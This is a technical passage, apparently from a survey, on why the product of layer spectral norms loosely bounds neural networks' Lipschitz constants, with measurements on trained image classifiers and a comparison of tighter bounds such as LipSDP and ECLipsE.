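The incoming weights are all 1 and the outgoing weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight vectors have Euclidean norm √d, so the product is d. If every bias is 1, the terms cancel in pairs, so f is zero everywhere and the true constant is 0. If every second bias is instead −1, so that b₁ = 1, b₂ = −1 and so on, the units with a negative outgoing weight switch on at x = −1 and the others at x = 1. Between these points, only the d/2 units with a negative outgoing weight are on. Each contributes a slope of −1, so f has slope −d/2. With 1,000 units, changing the biases raises the true constant from 0 to 500, while the product stays at 1,000.

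The same happens with smooth activation functions. For tanh, pairs of units cancel when their biases are equal but not when they differ, and the true constant again ranges from 0 to a fixed fraction of the product. For sine units, it can range from 0 to the full product. If all the biases are zero, a sum of n terms sin(x + bᵢ) has slope n at x = 0, which equals the product. If n is even and each bias is half a period larger than the last, neighbouring terms cancel and the constant is 0. In each case, the biases determine whether the steep parts of the units line up and add, or cancel.

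This kind of slack requires more than one layer. Kuang and colleagues prove that for a single layer that applies weights, a bias and an activation function in that order, the product equals the true constant for all but rare special cases of square weight matrices. Outside those special cases, some input puts every unit on the steepest part of its activation function at the same time. The slack appears once another weight matrix combines the units, because that matrix can add or subtract their slopes.

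Any method that computes a bound from the weights alone must return at least 500 for the 1,000-unit network, because 500 is the true constant for some biases. It must therefore return at least 500 even when other biases make the function zero. Kuang and colleagues point out that this applies to the bounds from semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimization), which are usually much tighter than the product.

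### Rescaling hidden units

ReLU satisfies ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for every positive c. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged at every input. However, this rescaling usually changes the product of the two layers' spectral norms.

The absolute-value network has the incoming weights 1 and −1 and the outgoing weights 1 and 1. Rescaling its first unit by c gives the weights c and −1 coming in, and 1/c and 1 going out. The norms are √(c² + 1) and √(1/c² + 1), and their product is

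c + 1/c.

The product is 2 at c = 1, as in the original network, 1,000.001 at c = 1,000, and just over a million at c = 10⁶. The function is still the absolute value of x, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Kuang and colleagues state a general theorem that every ReLU network has equivalent networks with arbitrarily large products. Strictly, some layer needs at least two units in use, because with only one unit the factors c and 1/c cancel in the product. They also cancel if every unit of a layer has the same c, so only uneven rescaling can change the product.

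Some of the misalignment described earlier comes from uneven scaling. Rescaling the first hidden unit by 10 and the second by 0.1 turns a pair of identity matrices into diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), and undoing the rescaling makes the product exact. In the absolute-value network, however, c + 1/c is never less than 2, so no rescaling can remove the slack. The sources of slack therefore overlap, and one cannot assign a separate factor to each and multiply them.

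The product is thus a property of a particular list of weights, not of the function they compute. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of one unit in AlexNet's first dense layer by a million and dividing its outgoing weights by a million would leave every prediction and adversarial example unchanged, but it would normally raise the product by several orders of magnitude. A large product alone therefore cannot explain why a network has adversarial examples.

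Rescaling can make the product arbitrarily misleading, but it is probably not the main reason why the products of trained networks are so large. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which in the absolute-value network is c² + 1/c² + 2 and is smallest at c = 1. Extreme scalings are therefore unlikely in networks trained with weight decay. When Kuang and colleagues searched for better scalings of a trained MNIST network, they lowered its product only modestly.

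Even with the best possible scaling, the product still depends on the particular weights used to compute a function. The dead-unit network computes the same function as a network whose weights are all zero, but its product is 10⁶ no matter how its hidden unit is rescaled.

The path-norm, by contrast, is unaffected by rescaling. In its simplest form, it is computed by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to an output, then adding up the products. A path through a rescaled unit gains one factor of c and one of 1/c, so its contribution stays the same. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) notes that the path-norm can be zero while the product of layer norms is arbitrarily large. For instance, this happens when the first layer has large weights into only one hidden unit and the second layer has large weights out of only another, with all other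 weights zero, so that no path connects the input to the output. Because the path-norm still depends only on the weights, it removes the slack from scaling but not the slack from gates. It is 2 for the absolute-value network and 10⁶ for the dead unit.

### All inputs and realistic inputs

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can be far above the sensitivity on real data, because it covers all possible inputs. Consider a network that receives the brightness x of a single pixel, between 0 and 1, and computes

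f(x) = ReLU(x) + 1000 · ReLU(x − 2).

The product of the network's layer spectral norms is about 1,414. Its true constant is 1,001, because both units are on when x is above 2. But pixel values lie between 0 and 1, where the slope is 1. The product is therefore only about 1.4 times the true constant, which is 1,001 times the sensitivity on actual pixels. Any valid bound over all inputs must be at least 1,001, so only a bound restricted to realistic inputs could be lower.

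Sanyal and colleagues say the product is a poor estimate partly because of misalignment and partly because realistic inputs span a small range. Khromov and Singh's effective constant accounts for this small range by covering only inputs on and near the data.

We can restrict the inputs at which we measure sensitivity, the changes we allow to them, or both. The effective constant restricts only the inputs, since the Jacobian norm at a photograph still allows for a small change in any direction. Comparing pairs of photographs restricts both. Sanyal and colleagues show the difference with a two-layer linear network, whose Jacobian is the same everywhere. Even if its layers are perfectly aligned, the ratio for two data points reaches the product only if they differ along the top input direction of the first layer. An attacker can choose any direction, so ratios between photographs can be very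 small in a network that is quite sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

Zou and colleagues found that AlexNet's Jacobian norms at individual photographs were much larger than the ratios of output change to input change between pairs of photographs. The direction of greatest stretch also varied considerably between photographs, and the stretch was this strong only for very small changes, weakening as the change grew.

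Zou and colleagues also compared 50 photographs of a tench, a freshwater fish, with 50 images of random noise. The Jacobian norms of the noise images clustered around a much lower value, so a network is not always more sensitive to inputs outside the data than to real ones. The researchers took this as evidence that the true constant was close to 1.44, the largest value they measured. The evidence is weak, because an image of this size has about 150,000 coordinates and the network could be steepest at an input that random sampling would almost never find. The true constant could be close to 1.44 or hundreds of times larger, so these measurements cannot determine how much of AlexNet's gap comes from slack in the product and how much from inputs that never occur.

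## Measurements of the gap on trained networks

Each measurement of the gap is the product bound divided by a sampled lower bound on the network's sensitivity, so it can overstate how loose the product bound is. The ratios discussed here range from about 3 for a network with two inputs to about 10⁴⁰ for the image classifier ResNet50.

### Three ways to measure sensitivity

The simplest method takes the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over many pairs of inputs x and y. It needs no derivatives, but it can miss most of a network's sensitivity. The reason is the identity

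f(x) − f(y) = J̄ (x − y),

where J̄ is the average of the Jacobians along the straight line from x to y. A pair gives a high ratio only if the network stays steep along much of the line, stretches the same direction throughout, and x − y points in that direction. Two photographs seldom meet these conditions.

The second method takes the largest Jacobian norm over the sampled inputs. A forward pass fixes the gates at each input, and power iteration then gives the norm. The method covers every direction of change at each sampled input, but it underestimates the network's maximum sensitivity if the network is steeper elsewhere. Khromov and Singh compared the two methods on a network with 256 hidden units, trained on MNIST1D, a dataset of 40-value signals. Before training, the largest Jacobian norm was 0.37 and the largest pair ratio was 0.17. After 50,000 passes through the training data, they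 were 19.4 and 8.8.

With few input dimensions, a grid can cover the whole region of interest. The largest Jacobian norm on the grid is only a lower bound on the region's maximum, because a steep patch could lie between grid points, but a fine grid could miss only a small patch. Scaman and Virmaux consider grid search efficient up to about five dimensions. For a signal of 40 values, even ten grid values per coordinate would require 10⁴⁰ points. In higher dimensions they used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local peak. In their two-dimensional tests, it found lower values than the grid did. Gradient ascent does not work for ReLU networks, because the Jacobian norm is constant wherever the gates stay the same, so its gradient there is zero.

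### AlexNet and GoogleNet

Zou and colleagues applied the first two methods to the convolutional part of their pretrained AlexNet. The largest Jacobian norm at 500 random ImageNet photographs was 1.44, and the largest pair ratio among a million random pairs was 0.00732. The product of the layer norms is about 1,700 times the largest Jacobian norm and 340,000 times the largest pair ratio.

The two measured values differ by a factor of about 200 because photographs are far apart and seldom differ in the steepest direction. Zou and colleagues moved away from an image along the top singular vector of the Jacobian at that image and divided the change in output by the length of the step. As the step shrank, this ratio approached the Jacobian norm very slowly. They note that photographs are much farther apart than 10⁻⁵, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Changing one pixel by one grey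 level is a step 100,000 times as long as that. The value of 1.44 is a real derivative, but the network may never stretch a change by that much if the change is large enough to store in an image file.

For each of 50 photographs, Zou and colleagues found the shortest step along the top singular vector, the steepest direction, that changed AlexNet's prediction. These steps were around 1,000 long, or about 1% of the length of the image. At that distance, the ratio of output change to step length along the singular vector had fallen far below the Jacobian norm, but this direction was still more effective than most random ones.

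The ratio of output change to input change is much higher for adversarial perturbations than for pairs of photographs. Khromov and Singh used perturbations of length up to 0.5 to attack six small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. On every network, the largest ratio was between 79% and 84% of the largest Jacobian norm at the training images.

For GoogleNet, Zou and colleagues obtained a product 2 × 10¹⁴ times the largest pair ratio. The product is this large because it combines 21 layer norms with a geometric mean of about 4.2, even though none exceeds 7.7. Zou and colleagues give no Jacobian norms for this network. If the Jacobian norms exceeded the pair ratios by the same factor of 200 as in AlexNet, the product would still be about 10¹² times too large.

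Scaman and Virmaux report a product of 3.62 × 10⁷ for AlexNet, more than 14,000 times the value from Zou and colleagues. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Scaman and Virmaux used different weights and included the dense layers, which contribute a factor of about 50 in the 2013 table. Input scaling could explain much of the remaining difference. The AlexNet of Zou and colleagues takes pixel values up to 255, which would account for a factor of 255 if Scaman and Virmaux's network takes values up to 1. Together with the dense layers, that gives a factor of about 12,700. Scaman and Virmaux don't state their input scaling, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

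Rescaling the inputs multiplies the product of spectral norms and every measured sensitivity by the same factor. This makes products from different copies of AlexNet hard to compare, but the ratio of product to sensitivity within one copy doesn't depend on the scale. Scaman and Virmaux did not measure AlexNet's sensitivity or determine how far their bounds lie above its true Lipschitz constant.

### ResNet50

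Khromov and Singh trained a much deeper network, ResNet50, on ImageNet three times. It has about fifty layers grouped into 16 residual blocks. They compared the product with the largest Jacobian norm of the class scores over 200,000 training images. The product was larger by about 40 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 300 per residual block if spread evenly. Even before training, the product was around 10²⁷, which they attribute to exponential growth with depth.

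Some of this slack could be avoided by treating each convolution in ResNet50 and the batch normalization after it as one layer. In a trained network, batch normalization multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a constant. Khromov and Singh treat it as a separate layer, whose factor is the largest of these numbers. But apart from the constant, the convolution and normalization form a single linear map, whose norm can be much smaller than the product of the two factors. This happens if the convolution's output is weak in the channel with the largest multiplier. Overestimating by a factor of 2 at each of fifty such pairs would inflate the product by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Khromov and Singh don't report how much of the gap arises this way.

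They used a subset of ImageNet because computing a Jacobian of 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns for each of the 1.2 million training images would have taken almost as much computation as training the network. To check how much a subset underestimates the largest Jacobian norm, they evaluated the smaller ResNet18 on the full training set, where the largest norm was about 279. The largest norm averaged 220 for random subsets of 50,000 images and 249 for subsets of 200,000, an increase of about 14 per doubling. At that rate, no feasible number of similar photographs would raise the estimate even tenfold, so the size of the subset cannot explain a gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

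Khromov and Singh also looked for larger Jacobian norms at inputs between the photographs. They took the 1,000 images with the largest norms, averaged every pair pixel by pixel, and computed the norms at these blends. The distribution of norms moved upwards, but by less than a factor of two. They cite this result when they discuss the gap on ResNet50, although they ran the search on ResNet18.

Searches on smaller networks gave similar results. For the MNIST1D network with 256 hidden units, Khromov and Singh computed the Jacobian norm at the test signals and a million blends of signals, as well as at the training signals. The largest norm stayed much closer to its value on the training set than to the product. Adding random noise to the signals also had little effect. On the six CIFAR-10 networks, they recomputed the Jacobian norms after moving each training image along its adversarial perturbation.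 The largest norm rose on three networks and fell on the other three, never by more than 6%.

### A nearly complete search in two dimensions

Khromov and Singh also built an example with an input region small enough to search almost completely. They drew 45 points from three overlapping clusters in the plane and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified every point correctly. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the 45 points and 144.2 on a grid of a million points covering the square from −5 to 5 in each coordinate. The product of the layer spectral norms was 389.1.

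Repeating the grid search on a square twice as wide gave 144.2 again, so including more distant inputs did not raise the estimate. Using only the training points had lowered it by 6%. Unless the grids missed a steeper region, the remaining factor of 2.7 arises because the product itself overstates the network's maximum sensitivity.

This network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to a boundary. Khromov and Singh expect the same of image classifiers, because adversarial examples show that their boundaries pass close to the data. The sampled figure could therefore plausibly be close to the effective constant. But 45 points cover a small square far better than a million photographs cover a space of 150,528 dimensions, so the close agreement in the plane may not hold for image classifiers.

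### The ratios side by side

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) gives pair ratios for two small networks, a fully connected one for MNIST and a convolutional one for CIFAR-10. The table below lists these with the other measurements.

| Network | Output measured | Upper figure (product) | Lower figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Zou and colleagues | Last convolutional layer | 2.51 × 10³ | 1.44 (Jacobian norm, 500 images) | 1,700 |
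| AlexNet, Zou and colleagues | Last convolutional layer | 2.51 × 10³ | 0.00732 (a million pairs) | 340,000 |
| GoogleNet, Zou and colleagues | Last convolutional layer | 9.67 × 10¹² | 0.0484 (a million pairs) | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| ResNet50, Khromov and Singh | Class scores | Plotted only | Plotted only (Jacobian norm, 200,000 images) | About 10⁴⁰ |
| Two-input network, Khromov and Singh | Class scores | 389.1 | 144.2 (Jacobian norm, grid) | 2.7 |
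| MNIST network, Bose | Network output | 997.5 | 27.93 (pairs of test images) | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 network, Bose | Network output | 727.1 | 19.28 (pairs of test images) | 38 |

The ratio depends considerably on the method, as the two rows for AlexNet show, and may also depend on the choice of pairs. In a separate run on CIFAR-10, with a product of 733, Bose found a largest pair ratio of only 2.25, which would make the product look 326 times too large instead of 38.

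### Whether the product follows the sensitivity

A loose bound could still be useful for comparing networks if it rose and fell with the measured sensitivity. Khromov and Singh tracked both figures during training, and the results were mixed. On MNIST1D with 256 hidden units, training multiplied the product by 66 and the largest Jacobian norm by 63, so the ratio of the product to the norm hardly changed. With 65,536 hidden units, the product grew tenfold and the Jacobian norm fortyfold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value. Khromov and Singh describe the two figures as drifting apart in these networks, which is true of the difference between them but not of their ratio.

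On ResNet50 the ratio did grow. According to the curves that Khromov and Singh fitted to the last third of training, the product rose about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the largest Jacobian norm rose by about 20%. The product therefore greatly overstates how much the network's sensitivity on photographs increased in this period.

The product also followed the sensitivity only partly as the width varied. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both the product and the sensitivity rose with the number of channels until the networks had about as many parameters as there were training images, and then fell. The test loss followed the same pattern, known as double descent. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, however, the product seemed to start rising again at large widths.

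In another experiment, the training loss included the largest Jacobian norm as a penalty. The test loss improved, but the product of layer spectral norms barely changed. Penalizing measured sensitivity can therefore benefit a network in a way that isn't reflected in its layer norms.

Khromov and Singh also trained networks on CIFAR-10 after shuffling some of the labels. The largest Jacobian norm rose with the share of shuffled labels as long as the network could memorize them, and fell once there were too many to memorize. Their explanation is that a network that can't fit random labels does best by giving nearly the same output everywhere, which makes its function very smooth.

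### Transformers

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product "arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound" for large networks in practice. But ordinary transformers have no finite product bound to compare with a measurement, so Khromov and Singh could report only Jacobian norms for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, obtained a finite bound on the Lipschitz constant by changing the architecture. They removed layer normalization, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, scaled down the attention scores more than usual and capped the norm of every weight matrix. Their language model with 145 million parameters predicted 39.5% of next tokens correctly, matching the accuracy of a standard model, but the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant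 was 10²⁶⁴.

This bound differs from a plain product of norms because the sensitivity of attention grows with the size of its inputs. Newhouse and colleagues therefore first calculate how large the activations in each layer could become, then use these limits to bound the layer's sensitivity. If the activation limits are too high, the sensitivity bounds are too. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry was 160, which they take as a sign that the bound may be loose.

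They are probably right, but the 160 is the size of an activation, not an output change divided by an input change, so it does not give a looseness factor. They also report no sampled lower bound on the constant. They measure distances by the root-mean-square size of the largest token vector, so 10²⁶⁴ is not directly comparable with the Euclidean figures in the table.

Individual parts of a transformer can come very close to their bounds. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. It also reports ratios of output change to input change as high as 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3, measured on questions about everyday physical situations. A very large bound for a whole transformer therefore does not imply that the bound for each part is loose. As with the layers of a ReLU network, each part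 may reach its limit, but not for the same input and direction as the others.

The tightness of a bound on one part of a network can also depend on how much information the bound uses. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) compared three bounds on the Jacobian norm of softmax, using the attention weights that the vision transformer ViT-L produced on ImageNet photographs. A bound from a classical eigenvalue theorem, which uses only the largest weight in each set, was too high by a factor of about 21 on average. A bound from earlier work was 85% too high, and the paper's own bound, which uses the two largest weights, was 3.5% too high. These bounds apply at particular inputs, so they do not provide the missing bound over all inputs.

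### What sampling cannot rule out

The main objection to these measurements is that a network could be extremely steep at inputs nobody has tested. Testing random noise does little to rule this out, because in a space of 150,528 dimensions a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to any given direction. The chance that a noise image lies within 87 degrees of a chosen direction is less than one in 10⁸⁰. A hidden unit that switches on only within that angle could add an enormous slope that noise images would practically never reveal.

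Measurements that level off as the sample grows can also be misleading. Bose split the MNIST test set into batches, found the largest pair ratio in each and averaged these maxima. The average rose from 15.2 for batches of 50 images to 27.6 for batches of 5,000, close to the overall maximum of 27.9. Bose interpreted this as convergence to the true constant. But a batch of 5,000 is half of the 10,000-image test set, and the average must approach 27.9 as the batches approach the size of the full set, even if the true constant is far higher.

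The searches by Khromov and Singh were better targeted because they started from real images, including those where the network was steepest. But none maximized the Jacobian norm directly, since the blends were simple averages and the adversarial perturbations were designed to increase the classification loss. All the searches on image classifiers also stayed fairly close to the data.

These searches therefore give good evidence about the effective constant, though not proof. ResNet18's sensitivity on and near its training images is probably not much higher than the largest sampled value, and there is no obvious reason why ResNet50 should be different. For most of their paper, Khromov and Singh claim only that the sampled value is closer to the effective constant than the product is, and their results support this. In an appendix, they also call the product an excessively loose estimator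 of the Lipschitz constant itself. That is very likely true, but it doesn't follow from sampling, because part of the factor of 10⁴⁰ could come from steep regions far from any photograph. Proving that the product is loose over all inputs requires a valid upper bound well below it, and researchers have so far computed such bounds mainly for much smaller networks.

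## Tighter upper bounds and how much slack they remove

A smaller valid upper bound can prove that the product is loose over all inputs, which sampling cannot do. If the product is 100 and another valid bound is 20, the true constant is at most 20, so the product overstates it by a factor of at least 5. Several families of methods compute such bounds, all using information about the network that the product leaves out.

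### Searching the gates between neighbouring layers

SeqLip, the refined bound of Scaman and Virmaux, accounts for the gates. It splits each middle weight matrix into two factors, each containing the square roots of the singular values, and leaves the first and last matrices whole. Each gate layer then sits between two matrices, and SeqLip finds the pattern of open and closed gates that maximizes the norm of the three multiplied together. The bound is the product of these maximum norms. For the matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), no pattern gives a norm above 1, so SeqLip returns the true constant of 1 instead of 100, the product of the spectral norms.

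SeqLip removes slack from misalignment between neighbouring layers, but it treats each gate layer separately, as if a single input could produce the pattern that maximizes the bound at every gate layer.

Large layers have too many gate patterns to test them all, so Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search there, which may miss the pattern that gives the largest value. The result can then fall below the true constant, as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Xu and Sivaranjani left SeqLip out of their comparisons in *ECLipsE* (2024) for this reason. The SeqLip values for AlexNet and the ten-layer MNIST network were five to seven times smaller than the product, but they are estimates and don't prove that the product is loose.

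### Using slopes between 0 and 1

The product bound uses only the fact that an activation function never enlarges a change in its input, so it allows slopes as low as −1. ReLU never has a negative slope. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the effect of ruling out negative slopes with the function σ(μx) − σ(λx), where μ > λ > 0. With μ = 3 and λ = 2, this function's slope can reach 3 + 2 = 5 if the slopes of σ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but it can't exceed 3 if they must lie between 0 and 1.

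The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, has a spectral norm product of 2 and a true Lipschitz constant of 1. If its activation function were the absolute value instead of ReLU, the same weights would compute |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, and the product would be exact. Both activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so any method that improves on 2 for the ReLU network must use more information about the activation function than that constant.

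One way to do this starts from the identity ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2. For a network with one hidden layer, the first term passes through both weight matrices as a linear map and the second gives half the usual product. The bound becomes

½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

For the absolute-value network, W₂W₁ is 0, so the bound is 1, which is the true constant. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this kind of decomposition, called loop transformation, as intermediate between the product and semidefinite programming. Expanding the two terms at every layer of a network with ℓ hidden layers produces 2^ℓ terms. The running time of CPLip, an earlier method by Combettes and Pesquet based on a similar decomposition, also grows exponentially with depth.

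### LipSDP

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, expresses the limits on the slopes as quadratic inequalities. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let vᵢ be the resulting difference in what enters hidden unit i, and zᵢ the difference in what leaves it. A slope between 0 and 1 means that zᵢ lies between 0 and vᵢ, or equivalently

zᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0.

For one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for a number ρ and nonnegative multipliers λᵢ such that

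‖W₂z‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ zᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², with v = W₁Δx,

for all vectors Δx and z, including those the network could never produce. In the actual network the sum is never negative, so dropping it leaves ‖W₂z‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a valid bound. With the multipliers along the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the condition holds exactly when the matrix with block rows (ρI, −W₁ᵀΛ) and (−ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂) has no negative eigenvalues. Its entries are linear in ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. Deeper networks lead to a larger matrix with a block for each layer.

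In the absolute-value network, an input change d gives v₁ = d and v₂ = −d. With both multipliers equal to 1, the left side of the condition simplifies to

d² − (d − z₁ + z₂)²,

which never exceeds d². So ρ = 1 is enough, and LipSDP finds the true constant.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* shows that one choice of multipliers gives exactly the product bound. LipSDP minimizes over all choices, so its optimum is never looser than the product bound.

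Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants, including LipSDP-Neuron, which has one multiplier per hidden unit, as above, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one per layer. For the pair diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 1, while LipSDP-Layer gives about 50, half the product of the spectral norms. The bounds differ because only separate multipliers can compensate for uneven scaling of the units.

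A single multiplier per layer can never reduce the product by more than a factor of 2 per hidden layer. It requires only that z·(v − z) ≥ 0 for the layer as a whole, so z can be any vector in the ball whose diameter runs from 0 to v. Some vector in this ball extends at least half the length of v along the next layer's top input direction or its opposite, so the bound must include at least half of the maximum stretch at each hidden layer. For AlexNet, which has seven hidden layers, the total reduction could be at most 128-fold.

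The third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints on pairs of units and is not valid. Xu and Sivaranjani credit the counterexample to *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). The flaw appears with just two ReLU units. Suppose one unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and the other's rises from −2 to −1. The inputs change by the same amount, but only the first unit's output changes. The pair constraint applies the slope limits to the difference between the units, so it would require both outputs to change by the same amount.

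Relations between units exist, but using them correctly takes a lot of computation. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), which uses similar programs to enclose a network's possible outputs, notes that treating ReLU units separately loosens the enclosure. It calls a complete description across all hidden layers computationally prohibitive, so it uses small blocks of units as a compromise.

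Kuang and colleagues cite a plot in the LipSDP paper as evidence that the product of spectral norms can be loose by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The plot is for a network with 100 hidden layers and weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, so it does not show that the product is this loose for a trained network. A factor of 10²⁰ spread over 100 layers is about 1.6 per layer.

### Solving the program layer by layer

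The cost of LipSDP rises steeply with depth because all multipliers belong to one large problem. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, however, and ECLipsE uses this structure to divide the matrix condition into a sequence of smaller ones. Starting with M₀ = I, it computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ

for each hidden layer, where Λᵢ again contains the multipliers, on a different scale. The final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_K M_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ.

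The product bound carries only one number from layer to layer, the greatest length a perturbation could have, whereas ECLipsE carries a matrix Mᵢ. This matrix describes an ellipsoid containing every possible change in layer i's output when the input changes by at most 1. The ellipsoid is longer in some directions than in others, so if the next layer mainly stretches a short direction, ECLipsE's bound grows less than the product bound.

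The division into smaller conditions is exact, but ECLipsE chooses each Λᵢ without accounting for layers beyond the next one, which can make its bound slightly looser than LipSDP-Neuron's. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer, given by a formula that ignores the next layer. The limit of a factor of 2 per hidden layer therefore also applies to it.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* generalizes the ECLipsE-Fast formula by adding a factor c between 0 and 2, with c = 1 giving the original. For the absolute-value network, the bound is √(2/c), which is 1.41 at c = 1 and approaches the true constant of 1 as c approaches 2. The paper also derives formulas with separate multipliers for each unit. All the formulas give valid bounds, but none is always the tightest, so one can compute several and keep the smallest. In the paper's experiments, the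 new bounds were consistently tighter than those from ECLipsE-Fast.

According to Xu and Sivaranjani, the computation needed for n hidden layers of m units is proportional to n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies LipSDP's computation by 16 but only doubles that of the other two. The table combines Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on random networks with timings by Fazlyab and colleagues, who used a different computer.

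| Method | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 hidden layer of 3,000 units | 12 minutes |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 30 layers of 80 units | No result within 15 minutes |
| LipSDP-Neuron, in five-layer pieces | 500 hidden layers of 100 units | 12 minutes |
| ECLipsE | 50 layers of 300 units | No result within 30 minutes |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50 layers of 1,000 units | 16 seconds |

Splitting a network into pieces makes LipSDP feasible at greater depth, but multiplying the pieces' bounds brings back the slack of the spectral norm product at every cut. Other ways of speeding up LipSDP can also loosen the bound. LipDiff, a reformulation of LipSDP for graphics processors, gave bounds 10,000 to a million times larger than the product on random networks with 50 layers.

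Convolutional networks are even harder to bound. A layer with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid has about 200,000 units, 67 times as many as the widest layer in the table. ECLipsE can treat a convolution as a dense layer only by writing out its enormous matrix. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) extended semidefinite bounds to convolutional and pooling layers by treating the network as a dynamical system in which each layer is one time step.

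### A three-layer MNIST network

Kuang and colleagues measured how much of the improvement comes from rescaling hidden units. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units to at least 97% accuracy on MNIST and computed three bounds.

| Bound | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | Not given |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

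They rescaled the network by using a standard optimizer to search for 200 positive factors, one per hidden unit, that minimize the product of spectral norms without changing the network's function. This closed 54% of the gap between the product and the ECLipsE bound in about a tenth of the time. They also report that the remaining gap almost disappears in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimizer.

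The ECLipsE bound of 17.88 shows that the product is at least 1.5 times too large for this network. The true factor could be much higher, because 17.88 is itself only an upper bound. On four similar networks with 100 to 400 units per hidden layer, Xu and Sivaranjani found that ECLipsE, ECLipsE-Fast and the two valid LipSDP variants gave very similar bounds wherever they finished in time. This agreement does not show that the bounds are close to the true constant, because the methods share the same sources of looseness.

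### What the weights leave out

Like the product, these semidefinite methods use the weights but not the biases. For the 1,000-unit network whose outgoing weights alternate in sign, LipSDP returns 500 whatever the biases are. No bound based on the weights alone can be lower, but when the units cancel, the network's true Lipschitz constant is zero.

LipSDP does not improve the bound for the dead-unit network, which multiplies the output of a ReLU by −1000 before a second ReLU. The network's weights would produce a slope of −10⁶ if a large positive bias activated the second ReLU, so LipSDP cannot return less than 10⁶, although the actual network is constant. Kuang and colleagues note that this kind of slack can grow exponentially with depth as it accumulates across layers.

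Fazlyab and colleagues tested MNIST networks with five hidden layers and found that LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip and CPLip. They also wrote that their bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants, using ‖W₆W₅⋯W₁‖, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, as a lower limit on the true constant. This norm equals the Jacobian norm at an input where every gate is open, but a ReLU network may have no such input, so the norm can exceed the true constant. In the dead-unit network, the corresponding norm is 10⁶, while the true constant is 0.

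The comparison shows that LipSDP came close to the best possible bound from the weights alone. With large enough positive biases, every gate would be open near the zero input, and the Jacobian there would be the product of the weight matrices. Any valid bound that ignores the biases must therefore be at least the norm of that product. It remains open whether the true Lipschitz constants of the trained networks were also this large.

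According to Kuang and colleagues, *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, October 2026) reduces some of this slack by combining semidefinite programming with an exponential-time algorithm. Such a combination can give tighter bounds on small networks, but its worst-case running time makes it unlikely to scale to large ones.

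### Restricting the inputs

Local methods do use the biases, because they calculate which values each unit can take within a chosen region. For example, in the single-pixel network ReLU(x) + 1000 · ReLU(x − 2), when the brightness x is between 0 and 1, the second unit's input is between −2 and −1. That unit therefore always outputs 0, and the local bound is 1.

RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2019) applies this idea to whole networks. It first calculates a range for the input of every hidden unit. If the range excludes zero, the unit's slope is fixed. Otherwise, the slope could be anything from 0 to 1. RecurJac then works through the layers to find lower and upper bounds on each entry of the Jacobian, which together bound its norm.

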